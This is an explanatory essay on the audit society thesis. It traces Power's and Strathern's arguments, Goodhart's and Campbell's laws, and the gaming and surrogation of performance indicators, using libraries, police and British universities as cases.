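# The audit society thesis: how formal indicators displace the purposes they were built to measure

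## What it means for an indicator to displace a purpose

The audit society thesis holds that when schools, hospitals, universities and police forces have to prove to outsiders that they perform well, they gradually rearrange their work around what outsiders can check, and the work suffers. The accounting scholar Michael Power set out the thesis in the 1990s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern sharpened it. "Audit" here means any check on an organisation's account of itself, not just an inspection of its financial records.

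Power was writing after a large change in how governments ran public services. Van Thiel and Leeuw's *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (2002) traces the change to the 1980s, when Western governments short of money began to hand services over to contractors and semi-independent agencies. A contract set out what each body had to deliver, often as a number of goods or services, and governments shifted from controlling inputs to monitoring results. Regulators and auditors multiplied, which Power called the "audit explosion".

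Critics of formal indicators often complain that the numbers have taken over. This complaint can refer to several different events, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### A library and its loans

The purpose of a town library is to serve readers. It lends them books, helps pupils with homework and helps people out of work with application forms. The town council cannot observe all of this, but it can count loans. The yearly number of loans is an indicator, a recorded quantity that people take to show how well the library serves its purpose. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines an indicator as a set of statistics standing in for something that nobody can measure directly.

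If a council tells a librarian to reach 60,000 loans, or makes next year's budget depend on the number of loans, it has set a target, which is a level of the indicator that somebody is under pressure to reach. If the library then plans its whole year to maximise loans because nobody knows how to plan for "serving readers", loans have become its proxy objective, which is a measurable goal it pursues in place of the one it cannot measure. Displacement happens when people shift effort, attention or beliefs from the purpose to the indicator.

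Pursuing a proxy can be reasonable. According to the philosophy paper *Against proxy*, proxies by definition leave out part of what people value, but they still allow decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. The difficulty is to say when maximising them leads to bad outcomes.

Indicators and targets are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform, and adds that the informative kind works best when people behave as if nobody were measuring them. But the management scholar V. F. Ridgway warned in 1956 that people tend to read even a purely informative measure as a definition of what matters in their job, a point that Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* identifies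 as the most quoted from that work. A council that counts loans only to plan its shelving can therefore create a target without meaning to.

### Five different events

Suppose the council does set the target. The librarian may shift effort to what the council counts by stocking more thrillers and ending the homework club. Nobody has cheated, and thriller readers are better off. The economist Peter Smith called this "tunnel vision" in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), meaning an emphasis on the quantified parts of a job at the expense of the rest.

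The librarian may instead raise the loan count without serving readers any better, which is gaming. If the library cuts its loan period from four weeks to one and counts each renewal as a loan, a reader who takes four weeks to read a novel produces four loans rather than one.

Staff may also falsify the records. Smith divided misrepresentation into fraud and "creative" reporting, where staff exploit their discretion over how to record an event, for example by logging a book left on a reading-room table as a loan. Two librarians in Florida went further in 2016 and invented a borrower, Chuck Finley, who took out 2,361 books in nine months. According to Mental Floss, the books were often returned within the hour, and the fake loans raised the branch's circulation by 3.9 per cent. The library system could discard books that went unused for long, and CBS News' *Florida Librarians Create Fake Patron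 To Keep Books* explains that the librarians wanted to keep certain titles on the shelves. They corrupted the indicator to protect what they saw as the library's purpose, so false records are poor evidence that staff have forgotten the purpose of their institution.

Forgetting the purpose is a separate event, in which staff come to believe that loans are the goal. A librarian who is asked whether the library had a good year answers that loans rose six per cent. Researchers call this surrogation. It involves no dishonesty, and it might outlast the target that caused it.

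Finally, the count may stop distinguishing good libraries from bad ones. Van Thiel and Leeuw call a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance the "performance paradox". They take from Meyer and Gupta the idea that indicators become less informative over time. One cause is "perverse learning", in which people find out what the assessors measure and manipulate it. An indicator can also become less informative because everybody improves until their scores are similar, because better performers replace poor ones, or because those in charge ignore the differences that remain.

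An indicator can even stop reflecting performance because the world has changed. Van Thiel and Leeuw give the case of the Dutch police, who were solving a falling percentage of crimes even though more offenders were being arrested, prosecuted and punished. Crime had become more violent, but the percentage weighted serious and petty offences equally. More offenders were also acting in groups, as vandals do, which lowered the number of crimes per arrested criminal. Wiebrens and Essers, who studied the figures, concluded that the indicator, rather than the police, was performing badly.

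This last event is a loss of information. The other four are changes in what people do, record or believe, and either sort can occur without the other. Take three branch libraries that lend 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 books a year and help 400, 600 and 800 people with forms. The loan figures put them in the right order. Now the council sets a target, and every branch lends 10,000 more books and halves its help with forms. The loan figures, at 50,000, 70,000 and 90,000, still put the branches in the right order, so a council comparing them has lost nothing, while 900 people a year go without help. (A council comparing this year with last would go wrong, since loans rose as the help fell. An indicator can stay good for one comparison and become useless for another.)

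Or suppose there is no target and the librarians change nothing, but readers at the best branch start borrowing e-books from a website that the count leaves out. The branch's count drops from 80,000 to 50,000, below that of the middling branch. The council can no longer identify its best library from the loan figures, yet no reader has lost anything. A study of whether an indicator still ranks performance correctly therefore does not establish whether anyone was harmed.

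### The idea before Power

Doubts about measuring public services predate the audit explosion. In a 1938 book, Clarence Ridley and the young Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating city services, including libraries. *Holding Accountability to Account* reports that they judged quantitative performance measures mostly inappropriate. Most services, they argued, had several purposes that someone would have to weigh against each other, and nobody could tell whether one city did better than another through competence or easier conditions. Their objection concerned the accuracy of the numbers and would hold even if nobody reacted to them.

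In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the sociologist Robert Merton described groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves. His 1940 essay on bureaucracy applied this idea to officials and called it the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs its officials to act reliably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly. The officials come to value following the rules for its own sake, and then apply a rule even where doing so defeats its purpose. Merton's argument applies even without an indicator, as long as people can follow the means more easily than they can judge the end.

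Ridgway applied the argument to numbers, calling quantitative measures undoubtedly useful but warning that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease" (quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*). Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises Ridgway's cases. A public employment office rated its interviewers on the number of interviews, so they interviewed fast and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked easy cases and left urgent, harder ones waiting. Production managers trying to set monthly records neglected repairs.

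Ridgway doubted that measuring more things would solve the problem. With several measures, each person has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining the measures into a single weighted score settles the trade-off, but when the US Air Force used such a score, it led to tension between crews, lower morale and distorted communication.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they looked for a monetary aggregate (a measure of the amount of money in the economy) that they might be able to steer. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was then at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that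 the oil shock and the property boom and bust might have explained some of this, but not why the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

Goodhart has since called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, but there is a plausible mechanism. McIntyre (2000) cites an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily create new types of asset, so when the authorities restrain one sort of money, business moves to another. Bankers had also seen how readily an indicator becomes a control. In 1969 the Treasury wanted figures on the overdrafts that banks had agreed but customers had not yet drawn. The heads of the big clearing banks resisted because they suspected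 that the statistics would lead almost at once to official limits on the total, and Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, comments that they were of course right.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, is Strathern's later and much broader rewording. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Goodhart was describing a statistical regularity and did not object to targets as such. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure. Similarly, the number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. On this reading, problems arise when people target something they only believe is related to what they care about.

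In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, for example, people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Campbell also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's work on police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter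 sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

Writers often treat Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as the same. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's arguably has precedence and that such formulations were specific at first. Goodhart claimed that a relationship between two quantities will fail the people who rely on it, which leaves open whether anyone else is worse off. Campbell predicted a similar loss and added damage to the work itself, so the loan figures become unreliable and the homework club closes too. He also claimed that the corruption grows as more decisions depend on the number.

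Davies's remedy of targeting the thing itself may well avoid Goodhart's problem but not Campbell's, because somebody still has to record the outcome. Campbell cited studies finding that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was that police recorded fewer offences and classified others as less serious. Health officers could presumably underreport smallpox in the same way if they lost their jobs over the figures.

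"Law" is too strong a word for either claim. Campbell thought that the census and the American cost-of-living index had held up rather well, and wanted research into why. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) identifies a common pressure in many kinds of system that pushes a proxy away from the goal behind it. But according to a University of Bonn interview about that work (2023), the pressure need not make the measure useless. Competition is one limit on it, since a firm whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive.

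### Three claims to test

The audit society thesis goes beyond all of these forerunners, and it bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that indicators reshape organisations. Ethnographers and interviewers can document how staff spend their days and what they say about it, and laboratory experiments can test whether people start to treat a measure as the goal. To show that the indicator caused the change, a study must also compare the organisation with itself before the indicator was introduced, or with similar organisations that weren't subject to it. The claim would be weakened if staff mostly filled in the forms and carried on as before.

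Another claim is that the reshaping harms the purposes behind the indicators. Evidence for this must include a measure of the purpose that carries no reward, such as patients' survival where the target is waiting time, or marks in a test that doesn't affect anyone's salary. Natural experiments, in which a target applies to some organisations but not to comparable ones, are the most useful, and statistical studies of many schools or surgeons can help. Economic models can show when sensible people responding to their incentives would cause harm, but not how often those conditions hold. If the independent measure improves along with the indicator, the claim fails for that case.

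The remaining claim is that the process sustains itself even when the people inside it criticise it. Interviews are the natural source of evidence, because a researcher has to find people who think an indicator is worthless but still supply data for it, and ask what they would lose by stopping. Evidence that organisations commonly drop indicators once their own staff have discredited them would count heavily against the claim.

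## Power's argument: organisations are remade so that they can be audited

In 1994 the think tank Demos published *The Audit Explosion*, a pamphlet by Michael Power of the London School of Economics (LSE). Power had noticed that the word "audit" had spread far beyond company accounts. People in Britain now heard of environmental, medical, forensic and intellectual property audits. In a chapter published the same year and then in a book, *The Audit Society* (1997), he asked why auditing had spread and how it affected the organisations being audited.

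Power argues, roughly, that governments and regulators want assurance about work they cannot watch, and that auditors can supply it cheaply only by checking an organisation's own controls and records rather than the work. Organisations therefore build controls and records that an auditor can check. In his account, these sometimes come to define good work and are sometimes an expensive show kept separate from it. He adds that outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one, so they respond to failures by calling for more auditing. Critics have disputed almost every step of this argument.

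Auditors also read Power's book. Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, which audits British central government, described it as "very influential in our thinking and in Treasury thinking". His testimony appears in a case study for the REF, the national exercise that grades research at British universities, so part of the record of Power's influence exists because universities had to show assessors the value of their research.

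### Why governments wanted more auditing

One of the three causes Power named was new public management, the reforms that moved governments from controlling inputs to monitoring results. British governments gave hospitals, schools and agencies more freedom over how they spent their money, but ministers still had to answer for the results. Auditing seemed to solve this problem because a ministry could stop giving instructions and still make each body account for itself afterwards. In a 1994 chapter, Power called audit "the shadow of hierarchy which saves the appearance of central control". Maltby (2007) quotes the phrase in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, while criticising the chapter page by page.

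Another cause was a wider demand for accountability and transparency. Here Power drew on agency theory, the usual explanation of company audits, which deals with cases where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whom it cannot watch. Shareholders cannot watch everything a manager does, and they will withhold their money if they suspect the worst, so an honest manager benefits from hiring a third party to vouch for the accounts. Power was concerned about what happens when governments apply this arrangement to hospitals. Whoever commissions the audit takes the role of the suspicious shareholder, and the surgeon is treated as a manager who may have something to hide, whether or not anybody distrusted surgeons before.

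The remaining cause was quality assurance, which came from manufacturing and brought a new style of regulation. Standards such as BS 5750, a British standard for quality systems, required a firm to write down its procedures, follow them and keep records showing that it had. Regulators began to work in the same way, checking whether a firm had a system for controlling itself. The Cadbury committee, which reported on British corporate governance in 1992, wanted directors to state whether their company's internal controls were effective, and auditors to report on those statements.

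Maltby objects that this history is far too short. The English Exchequer already had a powerful audit in the 1170s. Investors in the East India Company appointed auditors in the seventeenth century, and the cotton companies of Victorian Oldham used shareholders as amateur auditors and published the accounts in local newspapers. In the new industrial towns, elected auditors, government district auditors and professional accountants competed to audit the municipal corporations. By 1974 the professionals had won about two-thirds of this work, which Maltby considers neither a rapid nor an overwhelming victory.

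These cases undermine Power's claim that company auditing was the template and that the public sector copied it. They also make it hard to identify a time when people managed without audits, though Power implied there was one when he wrote that "action can no longer be coordinated by trust alone". But the later steps of his argument do not depend on this history. An old practice can still expand suddenly, and we cannot infer from the medieval Exchequer what auditors did to hospitals in the 1990s.

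### Control of control

Power described organisations that set objectives, choose measures for them, monitor the measures, report the results and then start again.

Suppose the council asks the town library to widen access to information. The librarian starts a computer class for beginners and measures it by attendance. Staff keep a register, and the librarian sends the council a yearly report. An inspector who wanted to know whether the class was any good would sit in on it. An auditor asks whether the library has written objectives with a measure for each, whether somebody keeps the register and checks it, and whether the report agrees with the register. The library passes or fails on these checks, however good or bad the class is.

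Power called this "control of control". The library monitors its class, and the auditor checks how the library monitors it. In the words of the 1994 chapter, "it is the auditee's own system for self-monitoring that is subject to inspection", where the auditee is the person or body under audit.

Auditors had practical reasons to work like this. Nobody can check every transaction of a large company, so financial auditors check a sample and rely on the company's internal controls for the rest. (Power doubted that the sampling was as scientific as auditors made it look.) Auditors also lacked the expertise to judge most of the work they now had to cover. An accountant who cannot judge whether a surgeon was right to operate can still check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations and whether the surgeons followed it.

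Checking the controls can also be at least as good as checking the work. An inspector sees one class on one afternoon, possibly after the tutor has prepared for a week, while an honest register covers the whole year. Control of control goes wrong when the controls have little to do with whether the class is any good, and an auditor who looks only at the controls will struggle to discover this.

Maltby also points out an apparent contradiction in Power's argument. On one page of the chapter, financial auditors promote the audit of systems, but on the next they dislike its checklists because these leave too little room for professional judgement. This is a problem for the idea that every new kind of audit descends from financial audit. It is less of a problem for the idea of control of control, because an auditor can be happy to rely on a client's systems and still resent having to judge them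 with a checklist.

### Making work auditable

An auditor needs evidence, and some activities leave more of it than others. Work is auditable when it leaves a record that an outsider can check.

The library could judge its computer class by asking the tutor which pupils can now manage alone online, or by counting signatures on the register. The tutor's judgement is much closer to the purpose of the class, but an auditor could verify it only by testing the pupils again, and another tutor might disagree. An auditor can check the signatures in an hour. A librarian who expects an audit therefore has a good reason to choose the signatures, even if the council has set no target and everyone involved knows they are the worse measure.

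Ridgway and Campbell wrote mostly about how people respond to an indicator after it has been chosen. Power's mechanism begins with the choice itself. An organisation's indicators may be poor from the start because their designers had the auditor in mind. The objectives can then change too. If the library can only report attendance, "widen access to information" soon becomes "raise attendance at classes", since an objective without an auditable measure looks like a gap in the system. Power concluded that "the 'performance' of the auditee is reduced to the possibility of being audited".

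The word "reduced" is too strong. Power applied the point to company law and British Standards Institution standards as well as to universities, and Maltby replies that such rules clearly do other things. Some standards help to identify electrical goods that could electrocute people, and the Companies Act of 1985 created sixty-nine offences for which a court could convict a director. A rule can be easy to audit and still serve its purpose. Whether it does depends on how much of that purpose leaves a record, and a kettle's insulation can be checked almost completely this way, while a lesson leaves little to check.

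In *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) looked for evidence of an audit society in health care, policing and schools, using official and unofficial reports and interviews with auditors, inspectors and auditees. They argued that audit was only one part of a broader "performance measurement society", in which inspection and self-assessment were also growing. They judged public sector audit an increasingly questionable function and sought to dispel myths about how visible it is to the public and how much it improves services.

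The breadth of this society is a difficulty for Power, because if inspectors and an organisation's own managers also want measures, the needs of auditors may not explain why an indicator looks as it does. Managers might prefer things they can count because counting is cheap, because a minister wants to publish a league table, or because the computer system already has a field for them. Power could reply that people prepare for audits that never come, much as they keep receipts in case the tax office asks. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a researcher would have to find out what people expected when they designed the indicator. The finding of Bowerman and colleagues is compatible with indicators reshaping organisations, but it suggests that auditing may be only one reason why they do.

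### What counts as an audit

Power deliberately left "audit" undefined. He wrote in 1994 that "it matters less what different audit practices 'really' are" than how people take up and use the idea. Humphrey and Owen (2000) debate how to define audit, among other points, in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*. Maltby mocks Power's refusal to define it. If only the word matters, she argues, the audit society must include the personal trainer who advertises an audit of the customer's muscles, and the Scottish school project in which children aged ten to twelve organise a health audit of their snacks.

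In *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), Power replied to his critics that the vagueness is part of the phenomenon. His reply has some merit, because a minister can promise "medical audit" without settling whether accountants will go through a hospital's files or doctors will discuss each other's cases in private. Doctors and accountants can both welcome the promise because they understand it differently. A strict definition at the outset would have hidden one reason the idea spread so easily.

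The reply works for a history of the idea, but much less well for a claim about effects. Doctors may learn from their mistakes when they review them in private, but may leave them out of the file if they expect an outsider to read it. Anyone who claims that audit has harmed medicine needs to say which of these practices did the harm.

### Comfort and trust

Auditing textbooks usually have a chapter on the "expectations gap". The public expects auditors to uncover fraud and to warn when a company is about to collapse, but auditors promise much less. Power called this gap a "political resource", though most people in the trade treat it as an embarrassment. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can point to the audits as proof that somebody is supervising the banks.

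A financial audit normally ends in a short opinion in standard wording. Readers learn that a qualified person has looked at the accounts and is satisfied, but they learn little about what the auditor examined, what worried them or how close the decision was. With so little to dispute, readers can only trust or distrust the opinion. This is why Power thought that audits tend to produce comfort more than criticism, and why the book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*.

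It also explains why failure does little to discredit auditing. Power wrote that "audit success or failure is never a public fact." When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor was careless, the managers deceived a careful auditor, or no audit could have found the problem. They tend to blame the particular firm or a gap in the rules, and the remedy is a stricter audit. By the end of the 1994 chapter, Power called a reduction in auditing "literally unthinkable".

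Maltby replies that Power overlooks the people who want audits to work. Investors, employees and creditors might have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Companies keep resisting the environmental and social audits that charities, pressure groups and trade unions demand, which they would have little reason to do if the results were always reassuring. In 1997 an audit by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, even though Nike had paid for the audit.

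The Nike audit shows that a paid auditor can find and report something very unwelcome. But Nike had commissioned the report for its own use, and the public saw it only because somebody leaked it, which gives some support to Power's account of what outsiders normally get to see. The collapse of the energy company Enron is also mixed evidence. It destroyed the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, whose failure was very public. Yet American legislators responded to this failure of audit with more control of control. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers assess their internal controls over financial reporting and made auditors report on that assessment.

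A related dispute concerns trust. In *The Audit Explosion*, Power contrasted two styles of control. One is quantitative, works from a distance and after the event, and assumes low trust. The other is qualitative, local and continuous, and assumes that people mostly want to do the job well. He feared that the distant style was replacing the local one, and described the audit society as one that "trusts auditors before operatives". David Hatherly, another accounting academic, argued that audit can restore trust.

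Audits seem able to either increase trust or reduce it, and a good deal depends on how much trust there was to begin with. Donors to a charity whose treasurer has stolen the funds will probably want to see audited accounts before they give again. Parents who already trust a school's teachers may suspect that something is wrong if each teacher must document every lesson. Power's examples came largely from professions that had enjoyed a lot of trust, so he was more likely to see audits reduce trust.

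Maltby suspects a less flattering reason for the choice of examples. In a 2003 essay, Power described the typical auditee as an expert exhausted by compliance who wonders why, after years of training, nobody trusts her any more. Maltby notes that this person is fairly senior, with her own filing cabinets, and hears in the whole literature "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Such anger would not refute the thesis, since angry people can be right. But it would be a reason for care with the evidence, because professionals who dislike being answerable to patients and students are not the best source on whether patients and students are worse off.

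### Two opposite ways to fail

Power's names for what can go wrong inside an organisation are decoupling and colonisation.

An organisation decouples an audit when it keeps the audit separate from its core activity. The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt official procedures to look legitimate and then leave them out of their daily work. The library might appoint a quality officer who writes the objectives, collects the signatures and meets the auditor, while the tutors teach as they always have. The class does not suffer directly, but the officer's salary could have paid for more classes, and the council thinks it has assurance about the teaching when the auditor has checked only a file.

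Colonisation happens when the values and routines of the audit enter the core activity and change it. The tutors start to judge their work by signatures. They replace the ten-week course with short drop-in sessions, which bring in more people, and lose patience with the pensioner who needs to go over everything four times. After a few years, new tutors learn to work this way from the start. Smith's "tunnel vision" covers the shift of effort towards whatever is counted. Colonisation also includes a change in what staff regard as good teaching, so it overlaps with surrogation.

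The remedies for decoupling and colonisation conflict. A council that suspects decoupling will send auditors closer to the classroom to see the real teaching, which is likely to make colonisation worse. If it fears colonisation instead, it will keep the auditors at a distance and may end up paying for a file that nobody uses.

Colonisation is an instance of indicators reshaping organisations, while decoupling is largely evidence against the claim that they do. When British local authorities brought a managerial audit into their children's homes in the 1990s, staff kept much of their old autonomy, and the homes carried out the audit only in part and sometimes as a ritual. A reader of Power can count this as support for the concept of decoupling, but the audit also failed to remake the organisation.

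Here the thesis risks becoming impossible to refute, because staff who ignore the audit can be said to have decoupled it, and staff who take it seriously to have been colonised by it. To be worth testing, the argument has to allow for other results. An audit might change the work and improve it, so that the pupils in the computer class learn more by some measure that the auditor never sees. Or staff might keep the audit separate from their work with little effort, in which case the ritual would matter little. Power argues that audits "often" have dysfunctional consequences because they impose their own values, but nobody can support that claim about frequency without also counting the audits that did some good.

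### An argument from documents and cases

Power accepted in 2000 that the argument is ultimately empirical, but the book is mainly a conceptual analysis supported by official reports, professional guidance, published standards and other people's case studies.

Documents like these are good evidence of what governments and regulators asked for, and they can show that the same template of objectives, measures, monitoring and reports appeared in hospitals, schools and factories at about the same time. A careful analysis can also help later researchers decide what to look for and show that a mechanism makes sense, as the one linking audits to the choice of poor measures does. But a hospital's quality manual is poor evidence of what happens on the ward. The documents cannot show how common the damage is, or whether the hospital would have changed in the same way without the auditors.

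Power acknowledged in 2003 that the evidence of harm was growing but limited, and that the hypothesis was most interesting where systematic evidence might be scarcest. But he also said the empirical challenge was to "focus research and data-gathering effort on the evidence of negative consequences". Maltby objects that anyone who follows this advice will find negative consequences whether or not they are typical.

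Methodologists call this sampling on the dependent variable, which means picking cases because they show the outcome in question. Suppose that 100 hospitals introduce a new audit. Care gets worse in 15 of them, improves in 15 and stays the same in 70. A researcher who looks for hospitals where auditing did damage will find up to 15 and can describe each one truthfully. A reader of those accounts would conclude that audits harm hospitals, although the average effect was zero. Care may also have worsened in 15 out of every 100 hospitals that had no new audit, so the audit might not explain even the bad cases. More examples of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs to choose hospitals without knowing how they turned out, and to include some that never had the audit.

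Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004) compared public management in eight countries. According to Maltby, they found that the role of audit had declined, and they called the audit explosion "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable". But if inspection and self-assessment were growing, as Bowerman and colleagues found in Britain, the number of audits in the narrow sense could fall while people spent more of their time proving their performance. Power could defend his thesis on those grounds, but he would have to give up the idea that auditing in particular caused this growth in checking.

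In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised, including that his argument sampled on the dependent variable and that it centred on the United Kingdom, where new public management arrived early and in a strong form. The process may be easier to see in Britain, but evidence from one country cannot show whether the reforms caused it or merely happened at the same time.

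The last weakness is that the book described a logic of auditability without a theory of how its effects persist and change. It can explain why an organisation adopts an audit of doubtful value, since having one looks respectable. It explains much less about why staff keep the audit going for decades after they have stopped believing in it. Power later addressed this gap with a model of how people come to produce audit trails, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021).

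### Records that nobody has to make

In the 1990s, auditees had to create records deliberately, for example by keeping a register, filling in a form or writing a policy. Digital systems now produce much of the record as a by-product. *Theorizing the economy of traces* (Power, 2022) responds to Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it, and to Mikkel Flyverbom's description of a society "overlit" by digital systems. Power accepts that their work obliges him to restate the dynamics of the audit society. He proposes to study how people and machines keep producing traces of every kind, and how those traces shape organisations, people and knowledge. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), he adds that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring.

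Power offers this as a research agenda, not a finding, but it would alter at least one step of the original argument. Library software can log every loan and catalogue search automatically. Staff then no longer choose a measure with the auditor in mind, because the data already exist and somebody else can decide afterwards what they indicate. Staff would spend less time on paperwork, but the measures might be no better, since they would depend on what the software happened to record. The log would include a reader's search for a benefits form but not the half hour a librarian spent helping the reader fill it in.

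## Strathern's critique and ethnographies of audited universities

The anthropologists who took up Power's idea had more direct evidence than official documents, because they taught in universities while the government was introducing audits of teaching and research. Marilyn Strathern had done fieldwork in Papua New Guinea and, according to Girton College, held Cambridge's chair of social anthropology from 1993 to 2008. Her essay *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is a commentary on the audit of British universities, including her own, rather than a field study.

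### Examining the examiners

In the 1990s, Teaching Quality Assessment scored each department's teaching and the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) graded its research. Strathern noticed that the teaching assessors looked more at the department's procedures for teaching and examining, which she called its "provision" for education, than at what students had learned. The RAE gave credit for a good "research culture" as well as for the research itself. Strathern likened this to "candidates getting marks for bringing their pencils into the exam", in a passage that Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes.

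In Crooked Timber's *Standards at UK universities* (2009), a British academic recalled that only about a nineteenth of a department's score in "subject review", a later name for the teaching assessment, came from watching classes. The rest depended on a paper trail that staff had spent months assembling.

This was Power's "control of control" applied to teaching, and it has a reasonable defence here. British universities set and mark their own examinations, so if assessors judged a department on its students' grades, it could raise them by marking more generously. A system in which a second examiner reads every script may be harder to fake.

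Strathern also pointed out that universities had helped to invent the practice they now complained about. Following Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, she traced numerical marking to a proposal at Cambridge in 1792 to give every answer a number so that examiners could rank the candidates. Once marks were recorded, people could set a mark for next year's students to reach. A description of what students had done became an expectation of what they ought to do, which Strathern called "a new morality of attainment". Two centuries later, university departments were themselves being rated and expected to improve their ratings.

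The date may be wrong. According to the historian Christopher Stray, quoted by the education writer Dave Cormier, Hoskin relied on a 1967 history of engineering at Cambridge, which credited the marks to an examiner named William Farish. Of that book's sources on Farish, only an 1837 obituary mentions marks.

A second early case is better documented. In *Audit Culture Revisited*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2015) describe how Sylvanus Thayer introduced a French system of arithmetic grading at the West Point military academy in 1817. Instructors tested every cadet daily, weekly and half-yearly on a seven-point scale and also graded his conduct. His final mark determined the prestige of his first appointment. Graduates carried the method into armouries, railways and the new industrial corporations. This account also goes back to Hoskin, writing with Richard Macve. Shore and Wright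 add that West Point produced the best civil engineers in the country, which complicates the view that numerical ranking began a decline.

### The sentence and the upper second

Hoskin's 1996 chapter on "the awful idea of accountability" extended Goodhart's law to measures in general. Strathern cited Hoskin for her version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later writers often credit neither Hoskin nor Strathern. A Times Higher Education article about examinations, for instance, attributes an almost identical sentence to Goodhart himself.

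People who quote the sentence usually leave out the next one, which is about degree results. British universities award first-class, upper second, lower second and third-class degrees. Strathern wrote that the more an upper second becomes an expectation, the poorer it becomes "as a discriminator of individual performances".

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and interviews only those with at least an upper second. If 50 of them have one, the rule halves the pile. If students and universities respond to such rules by raising that number to 90, the rule removes only ten people, and the employer learns very little about the rest.

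When a grade becomes common, it no longer separates one applicant from another, whether students have learned more or examiners have become more lenient. If students have learned more, the target has worked and the grade still shows that its holder reached a certain standard, which it doesn't if examiners have become more lenient. Strathern's example therefore shows that the grade has lost information, but not whether education got better or worse.

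The dispute over rising grades in Britain remains unresolved on this point. *University degrees*, a press article, reports that the share of candidates achieving an upper second rose from 61 to 66 per cent after 2007/08, when many recruiters were discarding applications from anybody below that class. It suggests that students may have worked harder to reach the employers' benchmark, and that lecturers may have explained better how to reach it. The academic on Crooked Timber had doubted that better teaching explained such improvements, because universities rewarded good teachers so little. The regulator in England compares the rise in high grades with what students' entry qualifications would predict. HEPI's *Why we should continue to measure ‘grade inflation’* (2024) objects that, by this standard, universities, unlike hospitals, are apparently not supposed to add value to the people they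 admit. To settle the matter, somebody would have to give students from different years the same examination and have it marked by people who did not know the year.

Strathern's wider argument was about conduct. She wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". The example of the upper second degree cannot support that claim, which needs evidence of how academics changed their work and what was lost as a result.

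### What insiders noticed

Cris Shore and Susan Wright have been collecting such evidence since the 1990s. Their 1999 article, *Audit Culture and Anthropology*, uses British higher education as a case study to trace how the idea of audit moved from accounting into universities, where its promoters described it in terms of "quality" and "empowerment". Their 2020 chapter, *The Kafkaesque Pursuit of ‘World Class’*, draws on ethnographic examples from Britain, Denmark and New Zealand. Shore and Wright argue that targets, appraisals and workload allocations reward some activities over others and also change how academics see their work and themselves.

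Their most vivid case is the novelist Marina Warner, who resigned from her professorship at the University of Essex in 2014. Warner had agreed to chair the Man Booker International Prize. Her dean had promised to cover her teaching, and the vice-chancellor had sent congratulations, since the prize would bring prestige and count as evidence of the "impact" of her research. A few months later the university wanted her to teach more. Another dean gave her a "Tariff of Expectations" with 17 targets, and the university would assess her against them twice a year. If she could not both teach and chair the prize, she could take a year's unpaid leave. The university would save her salary while still counting her research in the next national assessment.

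A table of staff turnover would show this as one resignation. Warner's account also conveys a change in meaning, because the university treated her publications in its offer as an asset it could keep while doing without her. Insiders are well placed to notice such changes.

The cause is much harder for them to establish. Warner herself attributed the new demands to cuts. Shore and Wright explain that the government had replaced most direct funding for teaching with student loans, so universities needed to attract students who paid high fees. A university in that position might have pressed its professors to teach more even if nobody had graded their research. The story also comes from one side of a dispute.

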